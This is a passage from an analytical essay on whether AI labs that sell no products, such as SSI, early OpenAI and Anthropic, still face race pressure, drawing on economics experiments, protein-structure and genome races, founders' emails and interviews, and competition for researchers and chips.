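A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, and it raises a player's expected earnings by more than two thirds even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, two players who both do this are much worse off than two who stay Safe. When it is 10 percent, they are slightly better off, so Unsafe play in that group isn't evidence that competition made people reckless.

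Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 choices from the second round onward. The participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to be related to Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

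The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In a simple version of the regression, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Some of this may not be copying, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance allows for this. In it, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 for players whose own last move was Safe, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

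The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two most detailed regressions, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third when both players had just chosen Safe (p = 0.048). In the other, which omits the player's first-round move, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again the further they trailed.

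The rules may also explain part of the effect. Because losers couldn't suffer a setback, a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 points. That choice would look like a desperate attempt to catch up even if the player had stopped trying to win.

SSI started behind in 2024, when it entered a field with several large companies. If the effect is real, a lab in that position would be tempted to save time on precautions, and more so if it saw the leaders doing the same. However, the players saw each other's moves and risk levels after every round, while AI labs mostly have to guess how careful their rivals are.

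The experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because every player had a rival. It also can't show whether customers matter, because the nearest thing to sales in the game was the points players earned each round, and every group received them on the same terms. Repeating the experiment with half of the pairs earning nothing until the finish would be a fairly direct test of whether giving up products makes people more careful.

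### Followers who give up

In experiments on patent races, players usually decide how much to invest in research, not how much risk to take. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which companies watch each other's progress. Players could change their spending during the race but couldn't be sure what it would achieve. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but investment rose with progress in general, so being tied may not have been the reason. Leaders didn't invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind, and a growing gap didn't turn the race into a monopoly. Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

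A later experiment fitted its theory better. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players choose between no effort, low effort and high effort in each period until one reached a target. Players paid for effort whether or not they won, and high effort cost more than three times as much as low effort. Each participant ran ten races from different starting positions. Players worked hardest when they were level, and followers worked least. Starting behind also reduced a player's chance of winning. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, similarly found that in most versions of a race with repeated prizes, one player tended to gain a lasting lead.

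Kassab and Xie's followers behaved quite differently from those in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, probably because they had to spend money to catch up and would lose it if they failed. In that game, an Unsafe move earned extra points at once and carried no penalty unless the player went on to win or tie. AI labs face both situations. A lab that is far behind would have to buy a great deal of compute to catch up, and might decide that this was hopeless, but skipping a safety test saves time and money. So a lab might give up on matching the leaders' spending and still take more risks than they do.

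Kassab and Xie's review of earlier work describes a patent-race experiment by Silipo, published in 2005, in which players could choose to cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they approached the finish. If AI labs behaved the same way, an agreement to go slowly would be most likely to fail when their models were most capable, and a lab's cooperation in the early years would be a poor guide to its behavior at the end.

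### Simulated races between AI companies

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Microsoft or Baidu, in the period leading up to AI that would radically transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in total. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen.

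In the games, the companies generally ended up racing each other. Players running them stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. They tried to gather researchers, compute and data. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the transformative technology at about the same time, so there was no single winner. Players found cooperation difficult and usually managed it only when a government imposed it. Even then, they often deceived each other about whether they were complying.

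The game is fairly weak evidence about labs without products. Its companies sell things, so commercial motives could explain their behaviour. The designers also built the game around conditions that resemble a race and meant it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that races occurred. The findings come from the facilitators' memories, and there was no comparison group. The difference between what players told governments and what they did is still relevant to a lab as private as SSI, because outsiders would find that kind of behaviour hardest to notice.

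### A research game with and without a rival

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested whether a rival makes people careless by giving 260 students at Arizona State University the same task, some with a rival and some without. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. Students could turn over as many tiles as they liked before guessing, but each one took time. A student who had turned over seven tiles and found six yellow would be right about 88 percent of the time by guessing yellow.

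Students without a rival gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each wrong guess. Their 20-minute limit already gave them some reason to hurry. The others played against an earlier student's recorded performance. If that student had already guessed a grid correctly, a later guess earned nothing, much as a scientist gets little credit for repeating a published discovery.

Students with a rival turned over fewer tiles and made more mistakes. In a pilot with 47 participants, the difference was about four tiles. To test whether competition would make people work harder instead of just stopping sooner, Tiokhin and Derex had some students solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile. The main experiment was inconclusive about whether competition made them solve the problems faster.

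Nobody in this game was selling anything, and the main difference between the two groups was whether someone else could get there first. The game therefore demonstrates race pressure more cleanly than Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. But the task was trivial, and the students competed for at most $10 on top of their $5 fee. People may behave better when they care about the work and have years to do it.

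### Important proteins and hasty work

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found a similar pattern among structural biologists, professional scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, fits a model of the molecule to the data, and deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Some of these scientists work in industry, but the immediate reward for solving a structure first is mainly credit, which helps with jobs and grants.

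Hill and Stein compared 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. To estimate how important scientists would have considered each project at the start, they predicted how often other papers would cite the structure. They call this measure "potential", and based it only on facts that a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The table compares projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

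| Outcome | How Hill and Stein measured it | High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether another team had already deposited a near-identical protein when the first team's structure came out | 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure | More than two months faster |
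| Quality | An index of three technical scores | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The three scores measure how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientists set aside, and how many parts of the molecule bend at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself, so a team can't make hasty work look better than it is. The measure of speed, however, leaves out the time a team spends growing crystals.

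Important proteins might be harder to solve, in which case their structures would be worse even without a race. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which made little difference. When they compared structures from the same laboratory head, the link between potential and quality became about a quarter weaker but remained clear, while the link between potential and speed was no longer statistically significant. In their January 2024 draft, they looked at human proteins separately. These attract more competition than proteins from other organisms and are slightly less complex on average, but their structures were still more than 0.2 standard deviations worse.

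The most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups. The US government funded these scientists to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins, so that later structures would be easier to work out. Being first mattered less to them, and only about 20 percent of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. They produced about 4,200 of the structures in the sample, and they used the same general method and the same archive as the other scientists.

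Hill and Stein found that the quality of protein structures fell less steeply with the protein's importance among structural genomics researchers than among other scientists. They compared important and unimportant proteins within each group, so the result doesn't depend on the two groups being equally skilled. If structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins were difficult, quality should have fallen just as steeply among the structural genomics researchers.

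This is the closest any of these studies comes to removing the race while keeping the work. The structural genomics groups may still have chosen important proteins that were easier to solve, or attracted people who cared less about recognition to begin with. A survey experiment by Hill and Stein helps with the second problem. They asked researchers in several fields how they would handle a project and randomly varied how competitive it seemed. Researchers who believed it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

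The comparison suggests that SSI's lack of customers matters less than what it would gain by being first. Neither university scientists nor structural genomics groups had anything to sell, but the university scientists did hastier work on important proteins because their careers depended more on credit.

### The penalty for coming second

Scientists say a team has been "scooped" when another team publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025) used the same archive to measure the effects of being scooped in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, and found that scooped teams received 21 percent fewer citations. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of the business school where Hill works, reports that the study covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. Research that came second was almost 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals and 24 percent less likely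 to become a highly cited "hit".

Despite these losses, second place is still worth a lot. In Hill and Stein's 2023 draft, scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, and the economists concluded that the races were not winner-take-all. If a penalty of this size makes scientists hurry, AI labs could feel race pressure even if the second lab to build superintelligence did nearly as well as the first.

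Scientists may also hurry because they overestimate the penalty for coming second. Kellogg Insight describes their fears as exaggerated. This matters for AI because nobody has yet come second in a race to superintelligence, so founders and investors can't check their beliefs against what happened to earlier losers. If they overestimate what the first lab will gain, they may take risks that the prize doesn't justify.

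### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international effort by publicly and charitably funded laboratories to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, and it was due to finish by 2005. The project sold nothing, and in 1996 its main laboratories agreed to put new sequence data online, normally within 24 hours, for anyone to use.

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome in three years with a faster method. Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some of the genes it found. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding so that its laboratory near Cambridge could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. In June a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held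 a hearing on what Celera's plans meant for the public project.

The project's leaders published a new five-year plan in October 1998. It moved the target date for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added an earlier goal, a "working draft" of at least 90 percent of the genome by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. Both sides announced drafts together at the White House on June 26, 2000, and published them in February 2001.

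The new goal set a lower standard as well as an earlier date. The project had been aiming for a nearly complete sequence with no more than one error in 10,000 letters. The public draft had about 150,000 gaps, and scientists had not yet worked out the order of many of the pieces. But the project kept working toward its original standard. It announced the finished sequence in April 2003, and the version its scientists described in 2004 had only 341 gaps.

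The change had other causes besides Celera. The previous five-year plan was running out in 1998, faster sequencing machines were becoming available, and many biologists preferred a rough sequence soon to a perfect one later. But a regular review can't explain the second change, which came only five months after the new plan. The project's leaders also wanted to prevent a company from controlling access to the human genome, which gave them a reason to compete that had nothing to do with revenue. Public funders might also have asked why they should keep paying for work that a company was about to do faster.

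Founders who start an AI lab because they distrust their rivals could easily reason in the same way. The genome race also shows that open publication may not end a race when only one side does it. The public laboratories shared their data immediately, so Celera, which didn't share its own on the same terms, could combine the two sets of data and stay in the race. Gan's remedy requires every lab to publish.

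### When a mistake can harm everyone

In most of these races, a mistake mainly hurt the person who made it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players risked only their own earnings, and a Safe player who lost to an Unsafe one still kept the few points from each round. A catastrophe caused by one AI lab would also hurt the careful labs, so staying behind is less attractive for them than it was in the game. A selfish lab would also ignore most of the harm to others, as in Gan's model, whereas the players bore all the harm from their Unsafe moves and still made them more than half the time.

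People may, however, be far more careful with strangers' lives than with a £2 bonus. Neither Fernández Domingos and Han nor Tiokhin and Derex tested this. SSI's founders say safety is the reason their company exists, so they may resist pressure that would have worked on a paid volunteer. An experiment in which an Unsafe move could wipe out the earnings of everyone in the room, or a donation to charity, would better show how strong this restraint is.

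Hasty protein structures harm the scientists who rely on them, but Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by doing an entirely new experiment. At about $120,000 per structure, they estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The public archive scores every structure, so anyone can see which ones need more work. AI labs have no equivalent score for safety, and if a lab skipped a test that would have caught a dangerous model, it might not have a chance to run the test later.

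The genome project's leaders could hurry without putting anyone in danger, since the worst result of a rough draft was a few more years of corrections. Their response is good evidence that an organisation with nothing to sell will change its schedule because of a rival, but much weaker evidence that it would do so if its own scientists thought hurrying might be deadly.

The structural genomics groups had funders who wanted a broad collection of structures and could get it whichever team finished first. For an AI lab to be in the same position, its backers would have to be willing to pay for careful work even after another lab had won. A government or charity might do that, but shareholders would do so only if they expected the lab's work to be worth something even if it finished second.

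## How AI labs with nothing to sell have responded to rivals

Many founders of AI labs believe that a mistake could be catastrophic, which gives them more reason not to rush than a volunteer playing for £2 or a biologist hoping for citations. A few labs have worked for years without customers while their rivals made progress, and their founders' words and decisions are the most direct evidence of whether such people race anyway. OpenAI is the best documented of these labs because a lawsuit made many of its founders' emails public. SSI is the clearest case of a lab that avoids products on purpose, but it has revealed much less.

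### OpenAI before it had customers

OpenAI's founders started it partly because of a rival, Google, which had bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab in London, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If somebody was going to build it anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that Musk and OpenAI released during their legal dispute.

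OpenAI's founders expected their independence from investors to protect them. In a draft of their launch announcement, they described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", much as SSI's founders later described their own company. Altman had also proposed requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk, one of OpenAI's main donors, set it a deadline even though it had no customers. Ten weeks after the launch, he wrote to the other founders that DeepMind's chance of success was growing every year. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that the best researchers would take notice. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Ilya Sutskever, who was calmer, replied that the team could produce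 a respectable result in six to nine months, but that changing the field would take longer, and that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing.

In a July 2017 memo on what it would take to build safe AGI, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 chips. Nine days later Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman agreed, and proposed turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually into a government project.

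The quickest reaction to a rival came in January 2018. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, sent Musk a chart showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a major conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each top university. Less than an hour later, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That evening Brockman replied that they had to change trajectory, and proposed growing to 300 people by the end of 2019 and 900 a year later. The previous July, Sutskever had planned for 200 people by January 2020, so the target for roughly the same date had risen by half in six months. Brockman may have had other reasons for the new figure, since the plan now included building custom chips and Musk was threatening to withdraw his support. Musk left the board the following month.

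Competition was only one reason OpenAI needed more money. Sutskever believed that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow, so he would have wanted a bigger computer even if Google had done no AI research. But a lab with no rivals would not need a hardware advantage, and it would have less reason to get the chips quickly.

The nonprofit couldn't pay for all this. Musk gave it under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. In the draft announcement, it wrote that it had "needed to scale much faster than we'd planned". It still had no products and hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI to work out how to make money, but it left open the possibility of licensing its technology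 sooner. In June 2020 it began offering paid access to its language model GPT-3.

OpenAI's founders first worried about Google, then decided they needed far more compute, took on investors to pay for it, and only after that began to sell. Customers can't have caused the urgency of 2016 or the expansion plans of 2017 and 2018, because OpenAI had no customers then.

Before it had anything to sell, OpenAI also planned to become more secretive. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI, because somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use its research to build an unsafe system. Until then, he thought sharing everything would help with recruitment. Two years later Karpathy gave a competitive reason to publish less, warning that if OpenAI couldn't keep up with Google, its published research might just be helping Google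 "for free". The lab had both safety and competitive reasons for secrecy, so the fact that it became more secretive doesn't show which mattered more.

Caution did slow OpenAI down in one case. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable articles, but withheld the full version for about nine months because it worried about misuse. It had no subscribers waiting for the model. The delay affected only the release, and OpenAI continued its research and went on to train GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

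None of the founders' published emails contains a proposal to cut safety work. Brockman wanted to do more of it, and when OpenAI was considering raising money by selling a digital currency, Altman took the safety team's objections to Musk. But the emails are an incomplete record, because each side in the dispute had an interest in what it released and the founders often settled things by phone. OpenAI was also working on robot hands and a program that played the video game Dota 2, so its researchers had few chances to skip a test that might have prevented a disaster. The emails are good evidence that rivals affected the lab's spending, hiring and structure, but weak evidence about its safety margin.

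### A promise to stop competing

Brockman also warned about racing in his January 2018 reply to Musk. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the lab published in April. OpenAI warned in it that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

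OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI's promise amounts to lowering e, the amount a team loses when another team wins. If Google had believed the promise, it would have had less reason to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

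But the promise applied only to a rival that OpenAI considered value-aligned, and Google might not have qualified. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create "an AGI dictatorship". OpenAI would also have needed to estimate a competitor's chance of success, which is hard when the competitor keeps its best results private. The founders gave no rule for a race in which both labs had a good chance of finishing within two years, when the pressure to cut corners might be greatest.

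In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it believed policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough to influence how AI affected society. It therefore planned to compete until the condition was met. No lab was close to AGI before OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, so OpenAI never had to act on the promise while it had no products.

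OpenAI tried to make the promise binding on its investors. In the draft announcement of March 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got a smaller payout or none, and everyone who invested had to agree that the Charter came first. A lab with customers could make the same promise, although giving up a business with subscribers and contracts would probably be harder than giving up a research project. SSI has not published a comparable commitment.

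### Sutskever's reasons for staying out of the market

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutskever about the strategy of SSI, then 17 months old. Sutskever said that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. He said it was nice to be able to concentrate on research and come out only when ready.

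Sutskever said that companies want a new model to score well on published tests when it comes out, so their researchers design training that resembles the tests. He thought this could partly explain why models got high scores but still made basic mistakes in ordinary work. A lab with no release date has no reason to train its models this way. He also thought that the success of scaling, or training larger models on more data, had led everyone to do the same thing. Companies like scaling because they know roughly what they will get for their money, whereas researchers looking for a new idea may find nothing.

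When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything on the way, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time, and because people needed to see powerful AI to understand it, not just read an essay about it. Over the past year he had come to care more about releasing AI gradually and in advance, which he said might affect SSI's plans. He didn't mention pressure from a rival or an investor.

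Patel also argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason for superintelligence to be different. Sutskever replied that any plan would involve a gradual release. He had come to think of superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, and who would have to learn by trial and error in the real world. This makes it harder to keep research and products apart, because such a system would need real jobs to learn from, and whoever provided them would probably be a customer.

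Sutskever didn't sound worried about being overtaken. He expected other companies' methods to improve for a while and then "peter out", and he thought a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He also expected several labs to build very powerful AI at roughly the same time. He said that whenever one company had made an advance, others had soon produced something similar and pushed prices down, and he expected companies to specialise in different kinds of work. In Gan's terms, he believed that later labs would keep a great deal.

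If SSI has been less hurried than other labs, these beliefs could explain it just as well as its lack of customers. Someone who thinks his rivals are taking the wrong approach has little reason to react when they release a better model. He might react quite differently if one of them found the idea he was working on. Patel pointed out that the first company with a humanlike learner could put copies of it into every job and combine what they learned, which would leave little for anyone else. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that it wouldn't happen that way.

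Competition seems to have had a clearer effect on SSI's secrecy. When Patel asked how researchers could make models learn as efficiently as people, Sutskever said that he had a lot of opinions but that "circumstances" made them hard to discuss. He also said that when a company releases a new kind of AI, competitors learn that something different is possible, even if they don't know how it works. A lab with an unusual idea can avoid giving that hint by releasing nothing. Sutskever didn't say what the circumstances were. They could include safety, but in 2016 he had argued for sharing everything in the short term.

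Sutskever also predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, every AI company would become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. He expected fierce competitors to start working together on safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do in a small way. In Silipo's patent-race experiment, by contrast, players stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. But those players weren't in danger of causing a catastrophe, and Sutskever expects fear of one to change how companies behave.

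If he is right, race pressure could fall just when it would be most dangerous. But his prediction depends on people seeing what AI can do. A lab that withheld its best model until the end would give rivals and the public no reason to become more cautious, which may be why he had become less certain about SSI's original plan.

### SSI scales up but releases nothing

In the same interview, Sutskever said that SSI had enough compute to prove that its ideas were right. By July 2026, with Nvidia's investment, the company had decided that its research was "worth scaling". Dina reported that Sutskever wrote, "Time to scale that SSI." SSI gave its own results as the reason and did not mention a competitor. A lab that follows its own schedule would expand like this when its experiments succeed, but a lab afraid of falling behind would buy the same computer and could easily announce it in the same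 words.

To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know what safety tests SSI required before it expanded, whether it passed them, and how much of the new compute it set aside for safety, none of which SSI has published.

The expansion led to rumours that SSI was about to release its first model. *Ilya新模型要来了* ("Ilya's new model is coming"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, collected several of them, and Globes reported more.

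| Date in 2026 | Who said it | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI | SSI planned to release its first model that month | A remark on a podcast |
| August 25 | Martin Casado of the venture firm a16z, another SSI investor | He had tried a model that would be the year's most important release | His own post, which named neither the model nor the lab |
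| August 25 | Andrew Curran, who writes about AI news | A lab outside the leading group had found a way for models to keep learning | Rumours that Curran described as unverified |
| August 26 | Unnamed experts quoted by Globes | SSI's model could update itself while reading a document | Speculation |

*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecast by the forecasting company FutureSearch, notes that the August rumour of a model came to nothing and that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had still produced no model, product or paper. It gives SSI a 3 percent chance of showing anything in 2026. Another FutureSearch forecast says that more rumours in October also proved wrong. SSI does not appear to have released anything by early December.

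Outsiders can't tell whether SSI postponed an August launch because its model wasn't ready or never planned a launch at all. If it did postpone one, it used the freedom its founders wanted. Baker and Casado both work for firms that would benefit from excitement about SSI, and the report that other investors are pressing Sutskever for progress has no named source. If they are pressing him, it has not yet led to a release.

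### Anthropic's first model and DeepMind's merger

Anthropic is better evidence that a lab without customers can wait to release a model. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it sold nothing for about two years. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI.

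Anthropic left a finished model unreleased for most of a year, which would have been much harder for a company with impatient subscribers. A rival's progress ended the wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic wrote that it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. By this reasoning, releasing Claude would no longer push other labs to go faster. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to enter the market then, since ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product.

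Anthropic did not hold back from training in the same way. It argued in the same statement that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so it needed to build them itself. A lab that reasons like this has to keep up with its rivals whether or not it sells anything, and the more it cares about safety research, the stronger its reason to keep up.

DeepMind had no product when Google bought it in 2014, and for years afterwards it worked mainly on research. In January 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, urged other AI developers not to "move fast and break things". Three months later, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Hassabis told staff that the combined lab would need to work faster.

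This was product competition, since ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, but it affected researchers who had never had to worry about customers. An owner with products can pass that pressure on to a lab in a way a minority investor can't. Sutskever told Patel that he had refused an offer from Meta to buy SSI. By staying independent, SSI avoided the position DeepMind was in when its owner needed a competitor to ChatGPT.

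### Where the insulation works and where it stops

The argument for giving up products is strongest when it comes to releases. SSI has gone two and a half years without one, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released model after model. It has not had to respond to any of them, because it has no launch dates to meet and no customers to lose to a better chatbot. Before they had products to sell, Anthropic was likewise able to leave Claude unreleased, and OpenAI was able to hold back GPT-2.

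A lab without products is also freer to pursue ideas that may take years. Karpathy warned Musk in 2018 that if OpenAI built a product from scratch, it would take attention away from research, and investors might push the lab in the wrong direction. SSI spent two years on its own approach before it decided to expand. If the safest way to build superintelligence takes longer to discover than the most profitable one, a lab like SSI, even if it cares who gets there first, has a better chance of finding it than a company that must improve its product every few months.

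Having nothing to sell seems to protect a lab from race pressure over releases, but not much else. OpenAI's founders compared themselves with Google when they decided how many people to hire, how many chips to buy and whether to remain a nonprofit. Anthropic wanted to train models near the frontier even when it was in no hurry to sell them. These decisions largely determine how fast a lab's models improve, and labs can make them under pressure without outsiders noticing.

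A lab without products can also start selling very quickly. Leonis Capital analysts note in a report published by 新浪科技 that an AI lab can go from a research breakthrough to paying customers in months, whereas companies in other research-heavy fields may need a decade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab all began without customers and were selling within five years. Rivals therefore can't assume that a lab without products will stay out of the market, especially when its founder hasn't ruled out selling.

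There are so few of these labs that it is hard to separate the effects of having no customers from the founders' own views. Comparing the two that Sutskever helped to lead partly avoids this problem. In 2017 he wanted the best results every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, but in 2025 he was content to work on ideas that might take 20 years.

Neither lab had customers at the time, so a lack of customers can't explain the difference. His view of what was holding AI back had changed. In 2017 he thought that researchers with enough chips would find the right algorithm, perhaps within six to eight years, and Google had far more chips. By 2025 he thought that everyone was missing an important idea, and Google's computing power gave it much less of an advantage in looking for one. SSI now believes that it has research worth scaling, so chips matter to it as they did to OpenAI in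 2017.

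## Competition for researchers and chips

To multiply its compute by ten, SSI has to persuade investors to pay for the chips and a supplier to deliver them. It also has to persuade researchers to work there instead of at a company that already has more chips. If investors, suppliers and researchers all prefer a lab that seems to be ahead, a lab that sells nothing still has a reason to hurry.

### How the need for inputs can reward speed

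Suppose two labs without products each have 40 researchers and enough money for two years. Both are looking for a way to train models on far less data. One lab finds it in March and the other in September. In April the first lab shows its results privately to investors, who triple its valuation, and it orders a much bigger computer. Researchers join because they want to use the computer, work with the people who made the discovery and own shares in the lab most likely to succeed. By the time the second lab gets the same result, investors have already seen it and some of the lab's staff have left. The second lab has lost money and people by being six months late, even though neither lab was competing for customers.

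Competition for researchers and chips puts race pressure on a lab that sells no products only if researchers care about the lab's progress when they choose where to work. The value of its shares must also depend on what people believe about that progress, and investors and chip suppliers must want to see progress before they commit. Finally, a lab that falls behind must find it hard to recover, or the delay would do it little lasting harm.

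A rising valuation lets a lab hire more people with fewer shares. At SSI's valuation of $32 billion, an offer of shares worth $100 million on paper takes just over 0.3 percent of the company. At its September 2024 valuation of $5 billion, the same offer would have taken 2 percent. A falling valuation reduces the value of the shares that employees already hold. If an AI project disappoints at Google, profits from its search engine still support the share price, but SSI has no profits, so its valuation depends on expectations.

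### Meta's offers to researchers

Meta tried to recruit researchers from other labs when it set up a superintelligence team in 2025. It began by trying to buy SSI. Hemmadi (2025), in *Meta tried to buy Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO*, relayed reports that Sutskever had turned down both a takeover bid and Meta's attempt to recruit him. *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* instead reports that the talks ended before a formal offer.

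Meta then hired Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and chief executive. SSI (2025) announced on July 3 that Gross had left on June 29 and that Sutskever would take over as chief executive. Sutskever told staff and investors that the company had the people and computing power it needed and knew how to proceed. Gross predicted "miracles" in his farewell message, which CTech quoted.

*Ilya Sutskever will lead Safe Superintelligence following his CEO’s exit* raised the question of why a co-founder would leave if SSI was close to its goal. A company with products could have answered with sales figures or a new model. SSI had published nothing, so a departure was one of the few clues outsiders had about its progress.

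When Patel raised the same question, Sutskever replied that the move had given Gross a way to turn a stake into cash soon, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Gross was also an investor, and Meta was discussing whether to buy out the venture fund he ran with Nat Friedman, another technology executive. SSI's technical staff already reported to Sutskever. The episode is therefore weak evidence about why researchers leave a lab. If Sutskever is right that only Gross left, SSI kept its researchers through an unusually aggressive hiring campaign, though they may have stayed because they thought SSI was ahead.

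OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that Meta was offering his staff $100 million and failing to attract them, but Fortune (2025) judged him at least partly wrong after four researchers left. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Meta signed all four on a single Friday. OpenAI had better models than Meta at the time, but Meta's advertising business earned enough to pay for researchers who could help it catch up. A lab without revenue that fell behind would have to offer shares whose value had probably just dropped.

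Meta also approached Thinking Machines Lab, which had nothing on sale that summer. Wired reported in July 2025 that more than a dozen of the lab's roughly 50 employees had received offers, one of them worth over $1 billion across several years, and that nobody had accepted. Meta disputed the details. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October, less than two weeks after the lab launched Tinker. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz. Accounts of why they left conflict, but the lab lost senior staff only after it started selling a product, which is evidence against the idea that a lack of products drives researchers away.

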